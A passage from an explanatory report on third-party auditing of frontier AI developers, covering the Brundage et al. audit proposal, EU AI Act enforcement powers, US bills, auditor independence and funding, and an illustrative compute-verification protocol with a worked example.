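These pilots depend on contracts that each developer negotiates separately. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more uniform system. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it keeps for internal use, and would see how it divides its compute. They would choose their own measures instead of reusing the company's. Their conclusions would be conditional and would expire when the conditions no longer held, for example after a model update.

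Each audit would state one of the proposal's four levels of assurance, so that readers could tell how much the auditors had relied on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach level 2 soon, at which auditors also sample a company's records. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2.

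Several of the proposal's authors work for groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would gain from a larger auditing industry. The paper suggests creating a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

### What regulators can demand

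A developer can end access for assessors it invited, but not for the European Commission. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access through a software interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can then impose measures ranging from an order to comply to withdrawal of the model from the market.

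These powers are now enforceable for newer models, and a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine. The Act therefore gives the AI Office nearly all the powers of a second physicist, including the equivalent of the power to stop a treatment. But it does not require the Office to recalculate every compute figure it receives. The Office must also protect trade secrets, so it may be unable to publish the inputs behind a correction.

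Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. The news outlet Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
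| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would provide the closest equivalent to the bank examiners Anthropic uses as a comparison, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who pays them and what they may see.

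### Secrets, security and money

Developers object that an outsider who sees their compute records learns how they build models. The concern is fair because the number of chips, the running time and the model's size would all help a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists who test their computer security. A developer could let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive files, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For compute, the published result can also be very short, since readers need to know whether the checker confirmed the total but don't need the number of parameters.

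Every outsider with access is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

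OpenAI keeps the work on its premises and on devices it provides. It also approves each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This lowers the risk of a leak but makes the check somewhat less independent, because a developer that owns the computers could see which records a checker opens and what the checker is looking for.

The checkers themselves would cost a modest amount. Apollo Research's team amounts to two person-years, or $1 million assuming $500,000 per person-year. That is about 0.6% of the $170 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at DeepSeek's rates. The developer's staff would also have to spend time finding and explaining records.

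Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from the developer for its November assessment, and neither did Transluce for its pilot, although METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. METR relies on outside funding instead, and reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026.

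Ties other than money can also make a checker less independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

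The November assessment weakens part of this argument, but not the point about revocable authority, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

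Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and require a waiting period for staff moving between auditors and developers. They would also standardise contracts so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They call for other ways of paying auditors but do not treat the problem as solved. One option is for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the checkers.

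### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below is an illustration modelled on the dose check. No regulator or developer uses it, and the action levels are suggestions. It assumes that the regulator picks an accredited outside checker and that the developer pays its fee to the regulator.

| When | What the developer lodges | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Fingerprints of the model design, starting weights and data; the number and type of chips; the rule for what counts as compute | Fixes the range of utilisation it would consider normal |
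| Every week | Fingerprints of new checkpoints; a list of every job in the data centre | Gets meter readings directly from the electricity company |
| Before testing | The benchmarks, scaffold, reasoning level and number of runs | Issues a random number for each run, so that it can count them |
| A week after training ends | An itemised compute total and the test scores, in a sealed file | Calculates its own figures, then opens the file |

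The sealed file keeps the checker from adjusting an assumption until the answers match, as happened with RadCalc in Edinburgh. The checker counts chip-hours from the raw logs and measures utilisation by timing a few randomly chosen training segments on the developer's cluster. A colleague who did not do the calculation compares the results. The checker also chooses the scaffold for tests of dangerous abilities.

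Someone must investigate if any of these limits is exceeded:

- 5% between the reported compute and the checker's recalculation from the logs
- 30% between the reported compute and an estimate from electricity use
- 2 percentage points on a 198-question benchmark, if both sides average 16 runs
- 1% of a week's chip-hours with no job to explain them
- any gap at all, if the two compute figures lie on opposite sides of a legal threshold

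The limit can be as tight as 5% because the developer and the checker use the same logs and counting rule. Outside estimates are uncertain mostly because they lack inputs that the checker has.

When a limit is exceeded, both sides recheck their own figures against the source records. Anyone who changes an input must record their name, the time and the reason. After ten working days, a second checker, also picked by the regulator, repeats the calculation from the beginning. Until this second check is finished, the developer follows the rules for the higher compute figure and may not describe the figure as checked. The checker then publishes whether it confirmed the figure, corrected it or could not resolve the dispute, and whether any redaction affects that conclusion. The regulator receives the full file.

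Suppose a developer with 20,000 H100 chips reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 6.65 million chip-hours at 38% utilisation. The weekly job lists also contain a fine-tuning run of 0.95 million chip-hours that was left out of the total by mistake. The checker counts 7.6 million chip-hours and calculates 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 14% more than reported and just over the EU's higher threshold. The meter shows 12 gigawatt-hours, but the reported chip-hours should have used about 10.6. That 13% gap would not have triggered an investigation by itself, but it supports the checker's figure.

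If the developer had also left the run out of its job lists, 0.95 million of the cluster's 3.36 million chip-hours that week would have been unexplained. To pass the check, the developer would have had to disguise the run as other work, and the checker could ask to recompute part of that work. In this case the omission was a mistake. The developer corrects the total and notifies the Commission, and the checker publishes the 14% correction without revealing the model's size.
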